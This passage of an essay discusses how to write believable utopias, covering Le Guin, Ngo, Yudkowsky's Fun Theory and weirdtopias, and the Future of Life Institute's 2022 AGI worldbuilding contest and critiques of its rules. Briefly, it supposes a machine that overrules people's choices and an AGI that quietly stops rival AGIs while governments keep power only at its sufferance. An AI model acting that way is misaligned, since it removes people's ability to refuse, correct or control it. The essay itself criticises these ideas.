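In *Demand the Impossible* (1986), the literary scholar Tom Moylan called novels of this kind "critical utopias". His examples were from the 1970s and included Le Guin's novel and Marge Piercy's *Woman on the Edge of Time*. These writers treated utopia as a dream rather than a blueprint, so they gave their good societies faults and left open whether those societies would last. Carter Hanson argues in the Society for Utopian Studies' *2018 SUS Conference Abstracts* that Piercy's future is precarious and that its people sustain it partly through rituals in which they remember the past together without revering it.

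In the same collection, Naomi Jacobs discusses a later Le Guin novel, *Always Coming Home*, in which a character called Pandora worries about how to write a utopia. Pandora fears that she will make everything fit too neatly and end up with "doll people". She also argues with an archivist from the future world, who dismisses the vision as a dream from a bad time.

Giving a utopia faults helps with two of Karnofsky's three problems, dullness and sameness. If a society might fail, its people have something to do, and if they disagree about how to run it, they can't all be the same. Faults help less with the third, strangeness. A writer can also make an unappealing society more interesting by having someone in it complain, without making it any more appealing. Nor do faults make a utopia more likely to work.

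Utopian studies was more political at the start than Karnofsky's account suggests. According to *The Party of Utopia* in the Los Angeles Review of Books, Lyman Tower Sargent, one of the field's early scholars, trained as a political scientist. The first official conference, in 1976, had 17 papers, mostly on social thought and action, and its participants visited local Shakers and Sufis. The Society for Utopian Studies has since moved away from that focus, and its 2018 papers include one on detox diets.

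Most scholars in the field are not trying to design a society. Wolcott (2024) introduces a collection of essays that has the rejection of blueprints as a major theme. According to Zárate (2025), in *Here and Now*, most scholars since 1990 have followed the sociologist Ruth Levitas, who defined utopia as the expression of a desire for a better way of being. By this definition, a utopia can succeed completely without describing a society to aim for.

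### The child in the basement

Some readers distrust even a well-written, attractive utopia because they assume something bad must lie behind it. Le Guin's 1973 story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" uses this distrust. Its narrator describes a happy city during its summer festival, but repeatedly worries that the reader doesn't believe in it. The narrator then adds that the whole city's happiness depends on the misery of a child locked in a filthy basement, and asks whether the city is more believable now.

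People often treat the story as a question about whether the many may benefit from the suffering of one. In 2026, icely noted in *icely's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, that many people had recently come to read it as showing that readers need a secret downside before they can believe in a utopia. TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling conventions, describes a standard version of this downside, in which the hero discovers that the perfect society suppresses individuality.

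One reply to icely defends the suspicion as a reasonable habit, because technology has many times seemed to promise abundance without delivering it, many of those who preached imminent utopia had bad intentions, and Soviet propaganda emphasized automation. This history is a good reason to distrust someone promoting a utopia, but a weaker reason to think that every great improvement needs a victim. The eradication of smallpox made the world much better, and although vaccination harmed a small number of people, the benefit to everyone else did not come from their suffering.

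A 2023 Salon article claims that every imagined utopia purposely leaves someone out. Its example is the Christian heaven, which it says would not be heaven if it included atheists. Many heavens do exclude people. Orwell suggested that the most vital passage ever written about heaven was the one in which Tertullian, an early Christian writer, explains that the saved will enjoy watching the damned being tortured. But some Christians believe that God will eventually save everyone, and a world without cancer leaves nobody out. Even so, it makes sense to ask who a utopia is for, as the article advises.

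### A list instead of a story

Richard Ngo's *Characterising utopia* (2020) lists many ways in which the future could be better, instead of telling a story. It groups them into individual lives, relationships with others and humanity overall. Ngo wrote it partly because transhumanists concentrate on individual traits such as happiness and intelligence, while most people say their relationships give their lives meaning. Novels about better-organised societies, such as *Walden Two*, by contrast, usually ignore how far technology could change people's lives.

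He therefore lists the end of loneliness alongside the end of ageing. He imagines friendships that last for astronomical lengths of time, and people who live to see their descendants branch into many families. He also wants people to have goals they might struggle to reach, because desires that can be satisfied effortlessly are not the best ones to have.

Ngo hesitated to publish the list because it felt naive and did not add up to a single coherent picture. He decided this was an advantage, since grand narratives are more seductive and more likely to miss the point. He also cited Karnofsky's finding that merely describing a utopia makes it sound centralised. The list format does seem to help, because a reader who dislikes Ngo's entry on free love can skip it, while a resident of Walden Two would have to live with any part they disliked.

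But a list can also hide conflicts between its items. Ngo wants families that grow together over thousands of years. He also wants people to be able to move on to new phases of life, which in extreme cases nobody in an earlier phase could understand. A woman who did this might no longer be able to talk to her children, and a novelist would have to write the scene where she tells them about her decision.

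*Characterising utopia* includes a section on changes that Ngo is unsure about, such as whether people should have more privacy or less, and whether they should merge their minds. He also thinks some improvements may undermine others. If people need less time for necessities, they can spend more of it competing for status, where one person can rise only if someone else falls. Ngo writes that he does not know how to solve this.

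## Would a good future seem alien or disturbing to us?

Karnofsky complains that descriptions of utopia sound alien. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that a really good future would itself be alien to us, so a writer who makes it feel familiar has got it wrong. He argued this in Fun Theory, a series of essays he posted on the blog Overcoming Bias in December 2008 and January 2009.

### What Fun Theory was for

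*Fun Theory*, as the LessWrong wiki defines it, is the study of how to design a future society for fun. "Fun" here includes love, learning, beauty, difficult problems and anything else that makes a life worth living.

Yudkowsky wanted to answer a common objection to research on ageing, that a very long life would be boring. He worried that nobody would work towards a future they couldn't imagine enjoying. He also wanted to reply to theodicy, the attempt to explain why a good God permits evil. One common explanation is that hardship makes people responsible and self-reliant. Yudkowsky replied that a benevolent designer could have built a world that teaches these traits better than ours, where someone who glances away for two seconds can spend the rest of their life in a wheelchair.

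Yudkowsky's essays were also relevant to his work on AI, because they set out how many things a good life needs and so showed how much a machine could leave out if it maximised only pleasure. Such a machine might keep every brain in permanent bliss and do away with friendship, curiosity and everything else people care about.

### Benjamin Franklin's visit

In *Eutopia is Scary* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines Benjamin Franklin, the eighteenth-century American statesman and scientist, arriving suddenly in the early twenty-first century. "Eutopia" is his word for a future that really is good, as opposed to a utopia designed to sound reassuring. He thinks Franklin would probably agree that life has improved, but would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. The argument goes like this:

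1. A visitor from the past would find parts of today's world shocking.
2. Some of those parts are real improvements on the visitor's own time.
3. We stand to a good future roughly as that visitor stands to us.
4. Parts of a good future would therefore shock us, and some of them would do so because they are better.

Yudkowsky supports the first premise mainly by pointing to past customs that shock us. A man may slap a woman in a film from 1950, and people in the sixteenth century set fire to cats for entertainment. Our customs would probably disgust people from those times too. He thinks people overlook this because they treat their own time as normal and see history as a series of absurd conditions that eventually ended.

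The visitor to Yudkowsky's future dislikes the improvement itself. A slave owner from Franklin's time, for example, might be appalled to see a black woman sentencing a white man in court. This differs from the suspicion behind Le Guin's story about Omelas, because Yudkowsky's future has no victim like the child in the basement.

The essay's conclusion is weaker than its title suggests. Some parts of a good future would shock us, but most of it might not. Benjamin Franklin, for example, lost a four-year-old son to smallpox, and would hardly be frightened to learn that nobody catches the disease any more.

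### Utopia, dystopia and weirdtopia

Yudkowsky tested the idea on himself by trying to invent a better world in which he would feel out of place. His earlier proposals for the future had been safe and sober, with everything voluntary and the exits clearly marked. This time he added any arguably good idea he thought of that offended him, but he never deliberately made the world worse.

He cared deeply about science as public knowledge, for instance, so he had his imaginary society get rid of textbooks. To its members, discussing science in public is much like giving away the end of a film. To his surprise, he found this world more attractive than any of his serious proposals, and began to wonder whether textbooks do take the fun out of science. He soon put another society with disturbing customs into his novella *Three Worlds Collide*.

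In *Building Weirdtopia* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky noticed that utopias and dystopias both confirm what their authors already believed. A libertarian would love to live in a world of free businesses and hate one of constant regulation, but would feel vindicated by both. Yudkowsky therefore added a third category, the weirdtopia, an arrangement that sounds wrong at first but might be better. He gave examples of all three for science. He left the weirdtopias for economics, sex, government, technology and the mind blank as an exercise for readers, who tried to fill them in in the comments.

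| | Utopia | Dystopia | Weirdtopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Science** | Most people have the equivalent of a degree, and great scientists are as famous as rock stars. | People find science boring or treasonous, and the government bans stem-cell research. | People keep discoveries secret so that others can have the pleasure of making them again. |
| **Government** | Citizens debate the few remaining public issues well and then vote. | A tyrant or a small group holds power with the help of rigged voting machines. | One reader's answer: every year the state picks a president at random and doesn't tell the person. |

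One way to fill in the third column is to look for an assumption that the other two share. In the science row, the shared assumption is that widespread knowledge is good, since people have it in the utopia and lack it in the dystopia. Yudkowsky drops this assumption and looks for a reason secrecy might be better, which he finds in the pleasure of discovery. Only one person can be the first to work out why the planets move as they do, and everyone else reads the answer in a book. If people hid what they knew, anyone could do revolutionary work, although they could never discuss it with each other.

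Commenters on *Eutopia is Scary* objected to hiding discoveries so that people could make them again. One thought that rediscovering what others had found and then hidden would be an artificial challenge, more like a game than like science. Another said that he would still look up a cure for cancer, because some things are worth a little cheating. This seems right, since a patient with a tumour wants a doctor who already knows about chemotherapy. Secrecy might do less harm in pure mathematics, but someone would still have to know all the discoveries to decide which were safe to hide.

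The reader's secret presidency, in which someone is president for a year without knowing it, is mostly a joke. Staff follow the president around, write down anything that sounds like a decree, and put it into effect after the year ends. Nobody could campaign for the job or enjoy the power, but officials would have to spy on someone for a year without permission, and a remark about a neighbour's dog might become law. Yudkowsky says that a novelist can use anything that isn't obvious, while someone doing Fun Theory needs an arrangement that is at least arguably better than the utopia. He also warns that many such ideas are bad and that our existing moral views are not all mistaken.

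Whether a future seems like a utopia or a weirdtopia depends on who is judging, and one that shocks most people might still be roughly what a few of them had wanted. In Yudkowsky's sexual utopia, there is no jealousy, everyone is bisexual, and nobody minds sex in public. A reader replied that this already seemed like a weirdtopia. Abolition would have shocked many of Franklin's neighbours, but not Benjamin Lay, a Quaker whose book against slavery Franklin printed.

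### Laws against dullness

Yudkowsky condensed the series into *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), a list of advice for novelists and futurists. Many of the laws deal with the dullness that Orwell and Karnofsky complained about. He tells writers to picture a typical day for someone who has had time to get used to utopia, rather than the moment they hear the good news, because the streets of gold that Orwell mentioned might be less fun after two months.

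Yudkowsky thinks making life easier doesn't always improve it, just as making a video game easier doesn't always improve the game. He would remove drudgery to make room for better problems, not to get rid of work. He also thinks people need experiences that teach them something new. *In Praise of Boredom* adds that we should seek this novelty at the middle levels of life, between basic activities like breathing and high-level values like caring about other minds. We shouldn't get bored with breathing or caring, but a puzzle we have already solved has nothing left to teach us.

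He wants people's lives to keep getting better, partly in ways they don't foresee, and he wants their actions to have lasting consequences. Playing one great video game after another does not make a life story. He also wants people to do more for themselves, with their own hands and with tools they understand, instead of pressing buttons that do incomprehensible things for them.

Other laws protect people from feeling unnecessary. Yudkowsky thinks most people dislike being overshadowed, and he criticises Banks's Culture because its Minds are so far above its humans. He would either keep such beings out of human affairs or change people's emotions so that they didn't mind. Competing with billions of other humans causes a similar problem. Our ancestors lived in bands of about fifty, where each person had a better chance of being the best at something.

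Karnofsky's waiting room, with its doors to different worlds, is less attractive under these laws than it looks. Yudkowsky argues that extra options can make people worse off, because they dwell on whatever they gave up. A way around a challenge also makes the challenge feel less real, even to someone who never takes it. For example, a woman climbing a mountain might feel differently about the climb if she could step through a door to the summit at any point.

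Changing people's brains could also prevent boredom by letting them enjoy the thousandth sunset as much as the first. Yudkowsky advises writers to change people's surroundings before their minds, because altering minds is harder and raises more ethical problems. This caution is sensible, but it doesn't show that people with altered minds would have worse lives.

He recommends that stories leave out the dark lord who is about to kill everyone and let the characters make life difficult for each other. *How the Ethisizer Almost Broke Story*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, scored who won each scene in twenty of the most profitable films. By that count, the villains were usually ahead at the end. Storytellers need trouble to hold an audience, and a good place to live may not have enough of it.

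### Progress or only change

Franklin's shock supports Yudkowsky's conclusion only if our world is better than Franklin's. A commenter on *31 Laws of Fun* asked how we know that it is. Perhaps parts of the present would horrify Franklin because they are horrifying and he thought about morality more clearly than we do.

Another commenter replied that Franklin's basic values, such as political liberty and scientific truth, are still ours. The commenter argued that the things that would horrify him are either really bad, like nuclear bombs, or break taboos that people have since lifted, like gay marriage, and that moral progress mostly means lifting taboos that get in the way of our basic values. Someone else answered that people who held those taboos probably thought of them as basic values too.

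Franklin himself owned slaves, but in old age he became president of an abolition society. He came to oppose slavery for reasons that were already available in the eighteenth century. His example suggests that people from an earlier time can recognise at least some later changes as improvements by their own standards, once they have thought about them.

*The Right Side of History*, published on Venkatesh Rao's site Contraptions, suggests that the truth we know at any time will probably never fully determine our moral choices, and points out that progress keeps creating new ones. For example, Franklin left no opinion on whether one person may run a thousand copies of another person's mind.

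Changes for the worse are shocking too. A Berliner from 1925 would rightly have found the Berlin of 1942 deeply disturbing. Yudkowsky accepts this point and says that very few of the changes that would disturb us are improvements. He finds "I shock you therefore I'm right" one of the most annoying bad arguments.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible futures and only 10 are good. All 10 good futures would disturb us, as would 900 of the 990 bad ones. If we learn that a future is disturbing, the chance that it is good rises only from 1 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. But if we learn that it is comfortable, we know it is bad, because all the good ones are disturbing.

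Now suppose that 2 of the 10 good futures would feel comfortable. Then 2 of the 92 comfortable futures are good, or about 2.2 per cent, compared with about 0.9 per cent of the disturbing ones, so feeling comfortable is a mildly good sign. It therefore matters a lot whether all good futures would disturb us or only most of them, and an analogy with Franklin can hardly show that all of them would.

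### Getting used to it

Yudkowsky claims only that a good future would shock people who arrived in it "without slow adaptation". Most people who reach it will have lived through the years in between, and gradual change may spare them the shock, as Karnofsky hoped.

Some people may adapt quickly to a future that would disturb them now. One commenter on *Eutopia is Scary* wrote that he would feel disgusted and afraid if he woke up in a future where having several partners at once was normal. Less than two years later, he was in such a relationship and delighted with it. He had decided that he disliked his own jealousy and that these relationships were better designed, though he suspected he was still putting together a flattering story about why he had changed.

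Another commenter thought Yudkowsky had exaggerated the shock, and recalled Darwin's accounts of how quickly people from remote islands got used to modern life. Darwin also wrote about Jemmy Button, a young man from Tierra del Fuego who had taken to gloves and polished shoes in England. Little more than a year after Button went home, Darwin found him living in his old way, with no wish to go back to England.

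People can apparently get used to a lot in a short time, but they can also get used to bad things. In many societies, people grew up with slavery and thought it normal. So people's comfort with a future after years of living in it is no better a guide to whether it is good than their shock on the first day.

### Czynski and Wagner on honest description

In January 2022, two commenters argued about this under the Future of Life Institute (FLI) announcement of its worldbuilding contest, which asked for hopeful, plausible worlds set in 2045. Czynski thought the contest should not exist. He cited Yudkowsky and said that any true good outcome must be scary, so a vision that isn't scary is false and publishing it is lying. He also worried that FLI's staff would come to believe the entries and use them to set priorities.

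Jackson Wagner replied that 2045 was not the final state of civilisation. If people solved alignment, they could ask their AI to change things slowly enough for everyone to adjust. He also argued that an honest description of even the most distant good future should be able to show why it is good. Otherwise, the people working towards it would have three options, all of them immoral:

- They could say nothing and take everybody there anyway.
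- They could make up a pleasant future that they didn't expect to happen.
- They could describe the real one so frighteningly that the public refused to go, even though it would have been good for them.

Wagner compared the problem to explaining infinity. Nobody can picture it, but comparing it to the stars in the sky is better than comparing it to apples in a bucket. He pointed out that frightening descriptions can mislead people too. Someone could horrify the American founders by telling them we sit in front of machines all day and eat packaged food from factories.

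Czynski answered that "no law of the universe" guarantees an appealing translation. Very different beings might have lives that are good for them but that nobody could make sound good in present human language. He granted that some point on the way there could probably be described attractively, but said that this might tell people little about what came later. A Parisian on the day Napoleon fell might have liked a vision of the Paris Commune, the revolutionary government that ran the city for about two months in 1871, but it would have misled him about the city's future. Of Wagner's three options, Czynski thought silence was roughly right, except that nobody alive today would endorse the real destination.

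Czynski is right that nothing guarantees an appealing translation. Wagner shows only that it would be very awkward if there were none. But Czynski's stronger claim, that every vision which isn't scary must be false, would be true only if every good future disturbed us. It also treats an incomplete description as a false one. A time traveller who told Franklin only that doctors had got rid of smallpox would be giving him true and welcome news, whereas a full tour of modern Philadelphia that showed him nothing he disliked would be deceptive. FLI asked for something closer to the full tour, so Czynski's objection applies more strongly to the contest than to a short list of hopes.

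Wagner's list also leaves out a better option. The traveller could tell Franklin about the end of smallpox, then about women voting and same-sex couples marrying, and explain why most people who live with these changes want to keep them. Franklin might object, but he would know what he was objecting to. This approach works only if the listener can understand the reasons. If the future contains minds whose reasons we could not follow, nobody can honestly ask us to approve of their way of life, but someone could ask us to approve of the next step and leave us able to stop after it.

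### Telling a strange good from a strange harm

One reader of *Eutopia is Scary* asked Claude 4, an AI model, to write a eutopia based on the essay. In the story, a woman called Maya is about to erase all her memories of David, her partner of seven years. Only 6 per cent of people in her society choose to keep such memories. Mental illness has almost disappeared, and there are no wars because nobody holds old grudges. David hopes that he and Maya will meet as strangers and fall in love again.

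Many readers would find this custom disturbing, but judging by the numbers above, their reaction is almost no evidence of whether it is good. It is more useful to ask whether the custom serves anything we already care about. This one does, since we care about peace and about being in love. But a clever person can defend nearly any custom this way, so the question only rules out the worst cases.

It is more revealing to look at who loses something and whether they can refuse. If David erases his memories, Maya loses the relationship even if she keeps her own. If they had a small daughter, she would lose both parents without having agreed to it. Another commenter imagined a brotherhood that takes in children, controls every minute of their lives and whips them for their failures. He found the idea incredibly appealing, but the children would have no say in it.

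We can also ask people who have lived both ways. The commenter who changed his mind about jealousy is a useful witness because he remembers his old view. Maya's society can't have such witnesses, because people who erase their memories no longer know what they lost, and the rest have never tried it. Even if almost everyone there were content with the custom, that would be very weak evidence in its favour. The society could get better evidence by storing the memories for ten years and letting people have them back. If thousands of people asked for theirs, that would be some evidence against the custom.

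These checks give fairly good answers for historical cases. Slavery fails because enslaved people could not refuse it, and same-sex marriage passes because the couples choose it and can divorce. But the checks come from our own values, and a wiser society might care less about consent than we do. A third commenter described a utopia with less freedom than we have now, in which a machine works out what is best for people and overrules them when they choose badly. He compared giving them more freedom to letting a child play in traffic.

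That world fails because nobody in it can refuse, though it might still be better than ours. People who keep the right to refuse can give it up later if they turn out not to need it. But if they give it up first and the machine is wrong about what is good for them, they may be unable to get it back.

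## What did the Future of Life Institute's 2022 contest ask for?

The contest that Czynski and Wagner argued about opened on 1 January 2022. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked people to invent a world in which humans live well alongside AGI, and to explain year by year how it came about. The *FLI January 2022 Newsletter* (2022) invited economists, film-makers, students and AI researchers to enter, as well as science-fiction fans.

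### The ground rules

FLI fixed some features of the world in advance:

- The year is 2045.
- AGI has existed for at least five years.
- Technology is improving fast, and AI is transforming one sector after another.
- The US, the EU and China have kept up a steady but uneasy balance of power.
- India, Africa and South America are rising quickly.
- Countries still face problems, but they have avoided major wars and global disasters.
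- Life in 2045 is not dystopian, and people have good reason to be hopeful.

Two organisers explained these choices in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). Yelizarova, who managed the contest, said that most of us could still be alive in 2045, which makes it easier to imagine than the distant future. She defined AGI as AI that is at least as good as a human at every task, a stricter standard than being able to do most intellectual work.

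Aguirre, FLI's executive vice-president, said FLI wanted AI to be the one big change, so it kept the rest of the world close to how it is now. He ruled out a world government and a world broken up into many small powers. He acknowledged "a little bit of tension" in the rules, since machines that could do most jobs would presumably change a great deal else, and he thought entrants should resolve it. On 21 January, FLI added a note to its announcement to explain that the rules should make people work out how to avoid wars, catastrophes and upsets in power as AGI arrives.

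### What an entry contained

An entry had four parts:

- a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with at least two events and one figure for each year
- two short stories of 750 to 1,000 words, each about a day in someone's life in 2045
- answers to 14 questions, nearly all with a limit of 250 words
- an original piece in another medium, such as a picture, a song or a video.

The parts had to fit together, so a story might show an institution from the timeline at work. A timeline that covered every year had at least 72 items. FLI marked down entries that covered fewer than 23 years and disqualified any that covered fewer than 10.

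The art requirement annoyed some readers of the Future of Life Institute announcement, who said they could write but had no other artistic skills. One planned to keep prompting an image generator until it produced something decent. Others replied that many people are not drawn in by prose alone, and that anyone who couldn't draw could join a team.

The questions made it hard for entrants to say only that AI had made everybody prosperous. One asked how much wealth inequality had risen or fallen since 2022, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same to 1 when one person has everything. Another asked for the life expectancy of the richest 1 per cent and the poorest 20 per cent. An entrant who answered 120 and 90 would have to explain the thirty-year gap.

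FLI also asked which human rights the US respected less than in 2022 and which it respected more, and asked the same about a second country. An entrant who imagined a government monitoring every large computer to keep AI safe, for example, might have to admit that people had lost some privacy. The question encouraged entrants to include faults like those Le Guin gave her anarchist moon.

The contest asked for little detail about safety. Entrants had 250 words to explain how their world had kept AGI safe and under control, which nobody knew how to do in 2022, and 500 words to describe who held power in the US, the EU and China.

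The dates and figures would let people check later whether the world was following the course an entry described. But an item such as "2031: GDP rises by 25 per cent" gives nobody anything to do, whereas a diplomat might be able to start working on "2031: the US and China agree to inspect each other's data centres".

### What FLI wanted from the entries

FLI wanted the contest to get people thinking more positively about the future and to produce ideas for its own policy work and for projects it could run or fund. It also hoped to find collaborators outside its usual network, particularly creative people, and to improve its messaging.

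FLI's staff were concerned about messaging in general, as well as gloomy films and novels. They thought that telling people a risk can be reduced gives them no reason to accept any risk in the first place. FLI hoped the winning worlds would show what people would get in return. It was considering publishing some of the stories or working with screenwriters to change attitudes more widely.

Aguirre compared society to a parent. A parent who imagines every accident that could happen to a child will prevent some of them, but one who imagines only accidents will overlook the child's opportunities. He didn't expect the world of 2045 to look like any of the entries, but he thought that having a goal usually brings people closer to it, even if they don't reach it.

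FLI had some reason to expect policy ideas from fiction. In 2019 it brought together 40 or 50 people for the Augmented Intelligence Summit, where they wrote stories and played people living in an imagined future under similar rules. Aguirre told FLI's podcast that the participants came up with the idea of AI assistants that have a legal duty to act in their user's interest, as a doctor or lawyer does. He said the idea led to two published papers, and he doubted that he and his colleagues would have thought along those lines otherwise.

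In this case fiction did lead to a proposal, although the legal scholar Jack Balkin had already argued that online companies should owe similar duties to the people whose data they hold. Yelizarova hoped the contest would produce more such proposals. *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* (2022), technology24foryou's repost of an article from the magazine IEEE Spectrum, quotes her as saying that if entrants suggested new institutions, "those can become actual policy efforts".

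The goals called for different kinds of stories. A story in which alignment turns out to be easy might cheer people up and give FLI something attractive to talk about, but it would be a poor source of policy because nobody can simply decide to make alignment easy.

### Entries, prizes and judging

The contest attracted 144 teams with 352 members from 44 countries. Some entrants already worked on existential risk. A joint team from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge and another research centre won a second prize, according to CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022).

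FLI offered $20,000 for first place, $10,000 each to two second-place teams, $2,000 each to five third-place teams and $1,000 each to ten fourth-place teams. The judges could also award up to five extra prizes of $2,000 for anything they liked, such as a good film in an otherwise weak entry. These prizes add up to at most $70,000, but the January newsletter put the total at more than $100,000, and technology24foryou put it at up to $140,000.

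Team size probably explains the difference. FLI offered larger teams more so that having to split a fixed prize wouldn't discourage them. Aguirre said a team of five would get double, so each member of a winning team of five would receive $8,000, while a solo winner would receive $20,000. If every prize went to a team of five, the total would be exactly $140,000. The amount FLI actually paid would depend on who won, and Jones (2022), in *FLI June 2022 Newsletter*, announced the winners without giving any sums.

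The judges had a month to choose 20 finalists, about one entry in seven. Members of the public then had a month to comment and say which futures they liked, and the judges used their feedback to rank the finalists. There were 18 ranked prizes, so nearly every finalist could expect to win one. Jones called the judging extensive but did not name the judges or say how they scored the entries.

FLI asked for worlds that were both plausible and aspirational. Aguirre described an aspirational world as one that people would like to live in, though Yelizarova said FLI was "not trying to push utopia". According to the contest page, a plausible world had to be believable and self-consistent, but it didn't have to be the most probable outcome. Aguirre added that it should obey the laws of physics and use technology that could exist by 2045.

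This is a weak test of plausibility. A story in which a family pays off its mortgage by winning the lottery is believable and internally consistent, because people do win lotteries, but it is bad financial advice. Public feedback was unlikely to correct this, since people asked which futures they like may well prefer a lucky one.

### Five years of AGI in a familiar world

Some readers thought no plausible world could follow the rules. One commenter on the Future of Life Institute announcement expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, and then a singularity, a change so fast and deep that the old world would be little guide to the new one. In that case, AGI could not be five years old and still transforming the economy sector by sector. Another reader found it strange that AGI should arrive without any surprising upset in who holds power. Czynski said that even a slow takeoff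 would disrupt geopolitics, and that the rules described "no takeoff at all".

Another commenter replied that the timing could work. If growth reaches 9 per cent a year halfway through the eight-year doubling that defines a slow takeoff, four years of that doubling remain. The next doubling takes at least two more, so the singularity is more than six years away. If we call the AI at the halfway point "AGI", it can be five years old in a world we would still recognise.

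But this reply partly depends on choosing a modest kind of AGI. Yelizarova's AGI is at least as good as a human at everything, including AI research, so it is harder to believe that it would go five years without greatly speeding up its own development.

Czynski answered that an eight-year doubling would cause massive disruption anyway. China's recent history offers some support for this. Its economy grew by roughly 10 per cent a year for three decades, which greatly changed the balance of power. But that growth did not cause a major war, and "steady but uneasy" is a reasonable description of relations between the US and China for much of the period.

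One of FLI's organisers defended the rules, saying they deliberately varied one thing at a time. The rules were meant to describe a world that was interesting but not too interesting, and FLI planned to try more radical assumptions later. The organiser added that forecasts on the website Metaculus put the chance of a takeoff lasting more than 60 months at about 20 per cent. A critic called this figure more or less random, then withdrew part of the criticism after learning how Metaculus works. The critic still doubted that a site less than ten years old could have a track record on questions that take decades to settle.

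FLI's contest rules changed one thing and held others steady, even though the change would itself affect them. The rules therefore make little sense as a forecast, but they work as an assignment to figure out how those things could be kept steady. An engineer might similarly be asked where to put flood walls so that a town's streets stay dry if the river rises by three metres. FLI's note of 21 January suggests that it meant the rules as an assignment.

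Wagner, who was not on FLI's staff, defended the rules in the same way, as a goal that most people could accept. Chinese readers would not be happy with a future in which a nuclear war had destroyed their country, and few people anywhere would want an economy that doubled every two months. Entrants then had to find the most plausible path to this goal, even if it was unlikely. Wagner thought a story about an outcome with a 30 per cent chance was fine, but worried that one about an outcome with a 0.001 per cent chance would mislead people.

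He and others suggested several such paths. People with an aligned AGI might ask it to go slowly, perhaps by limiting growth to 15 per cent a year. AI might also stop improving at a level near our own, which Wagner thought very unlikely. Some entrants sidelined AGI. In *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, Wagner describes one finalist's world where people keep AGI away from practical affairs while narrower kinds of AI remake everything.

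Czynski objected that going slowly would not stay safe, because a second group would soon build its own AGI and use it less gently. Someone replied that the first AGI could quietly prevent this. But then the US, the EU and China would have power only as long as the AGI let them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI development, had already proposed a version of this world, in which an AGI leaves decisions to the old governments because people want those governments to still matter. His version fits the wording of the rule about a balance of power, but it lacks most of what makes such a balance reassuring.

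Wagner also noticed that an entry could follow every rule and still describe a world heading for disaster. If nobody had solved alignment and a slow takeoff were going to kill everyone in 2050, people in 2045 would see only better medicine and a growing economy. He expected the judges to mark such an entry harshly, but the rules covered only the world in 2045 and did not require that things go well afterward.

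So it is possible to follow the rules without contradiction, given a modest AGI, a great deal of restraint or some luck. The remaining objection is that the rules describe an unlikely world. That objection matters much less if people treat this world as a goal than if they treat it as a forecast.

### Playing on easy mode

Kokotajlo had a different objection, which would apply even if the rules were perfectly consistent. He supported asking for a good future that would appeal to most people. His worry was about how writers would get there:

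1. Whether the future goes well depends partly on things that we can hardly influence, such as the speed of takeoff and how difficult alignment is.
2. Writers who have to reach a good outcome will tend to choose favourable settings for these things.
3. Their stories will therefore be unrealistic about the conditions people face, as well as about how well things turn out.
4. People who take the stories as targets will choose policies that work only under the favourable conditions.

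He compared this to preparing for COVID in January 2020 by asking people for optimistic stories in which few people die and the economy hardly suffers. In those stories, the virus would be less infectious and less deadly than it really was, masks and vaccines would work better, and more people would obey the lockdowns. Each change would be small, but there might be a thousand of them, and hundreds would involve things no government could alter.

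Suppose a government plans its lockdown from these stories, in which, say, each infected person infects 1.5 others. A lockdown that prevents 40 per cent of infections would cut that number to 0.9, and an outbreak of 100 new cases would shrink to about 35 after ten rounds of infection. But if each person with the real virus infects three others, the same lockdown would cut the number only to 1.8, and the 100 new cases would grow to more than 35,000 over the same ten rounds. As Kokotajlo put it, the lockdown is harsh enough to be disruptive but not harsh enough to control the virus.

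These numbers are invented, and a real government would measure how fast the virus was spreading instead of taking the figure from a story. Within weeks, doctors could estimate how infectious COVID was. The problem is worse for AI because nobody can yet measure how hard it will be to align a superintelligence, so someone who picks up a hopeful assumption from a story may not find out in time that it was wrong.

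Kokotajlo didn't mind if a story's actions were very hard to carry out, because people can work towards something difficult. He called it cheating only when the writer set the background conditions to "easy mode". He advised FLI to explain this to entrants and tell them that judges would mark down lucky worlds. He thought it even more important to warn anyone who later used the entries as inspiration.

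The organiser who replied agreed that the interesting stories were the ones where things go well because of what people do, not because of luck, and said FLI would consider changing the rules to emphasise this. The note of 21 January directs attention to how people might avoid disaster, but the rules stayed the same. An entry could still be plausible in FLI's sense even if its whole history depended on a slow takeoff and an easy alignment problem.

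Wagner called the objection a fair criticism and predicted that some writers would say alignment had turned out to be surprisingly easy. He defended the rules as a goal, comparing unlikely but specific stories to the business plan of a rocket company that intends to build a small rocket, win NASA contracts and eventually settle Mars. This defence doesn't answer the objection, because the company's plan, though extremely ambitious, consisted of things it could try to do, while a story that assumes alignment is easy relies on something people can't control.

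Wagner later entered the contest himself and became a finalist. He admitted that he had made his task easier by making it seem effortless for governments to adopt prediction markets (where people bet on future events) and other new ways of making decisions. By Kokotajlo's standard this is not really cheating, since people could achieve these reforms with enough work, but it hides how much work, which someone planning to campaign for them would want to know.

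He was also surprised by how gloomy many of the other entries were about large corporations and the climate. Their writers were less worried about alignment, and he thought many of them didn't realise it was difficult. This is one contestant's impression, but it suggests that telling people not to cheat would have solved only part of the problem, because a writer who doesn't know that alignment is hard can make it easy in their story without noticing.

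These replies do not answer the easy-mode objection, which is more damaging than the charge of contradiction because it applies to any hopeful story used as a source of policy. But it does not rule out every idea in such a story. Readers can ask of any proposal in the entries whether it would still help if alignment were hard or takeoff lasted six months. The assistants with a legal duty to their users do fairly well on this test. People would benefit from them in a slow takeoff, or if AI never got much better than it is now. In a very fast takeoff they would probably make little difference, but they would not do much harm. A safety treaty that takes ten years to negotiate does worse, because governments that relied on it in a fast takeoff would still be negotiating it when they needed it.

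## What did the winning worlds look like?

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 podcast series *Imagine A World* presents eight of the winning worlds through interviews with people who made them. The worlds are "To Light", "Peace Through Prophecy", "Core Central", "Crossing Points", "Digital Nations", "Computing Counsel", "Hall of Mirrors" and "AI for the People". The institute doesn't endorse any of them, and asks listeners whether they would want to live in each one.

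All eight had to follow the contest's rules, but the authors disagree about almost everything else, including whether the world should have one leading AI or several for every person.

### "To Light" and the inspection of AI

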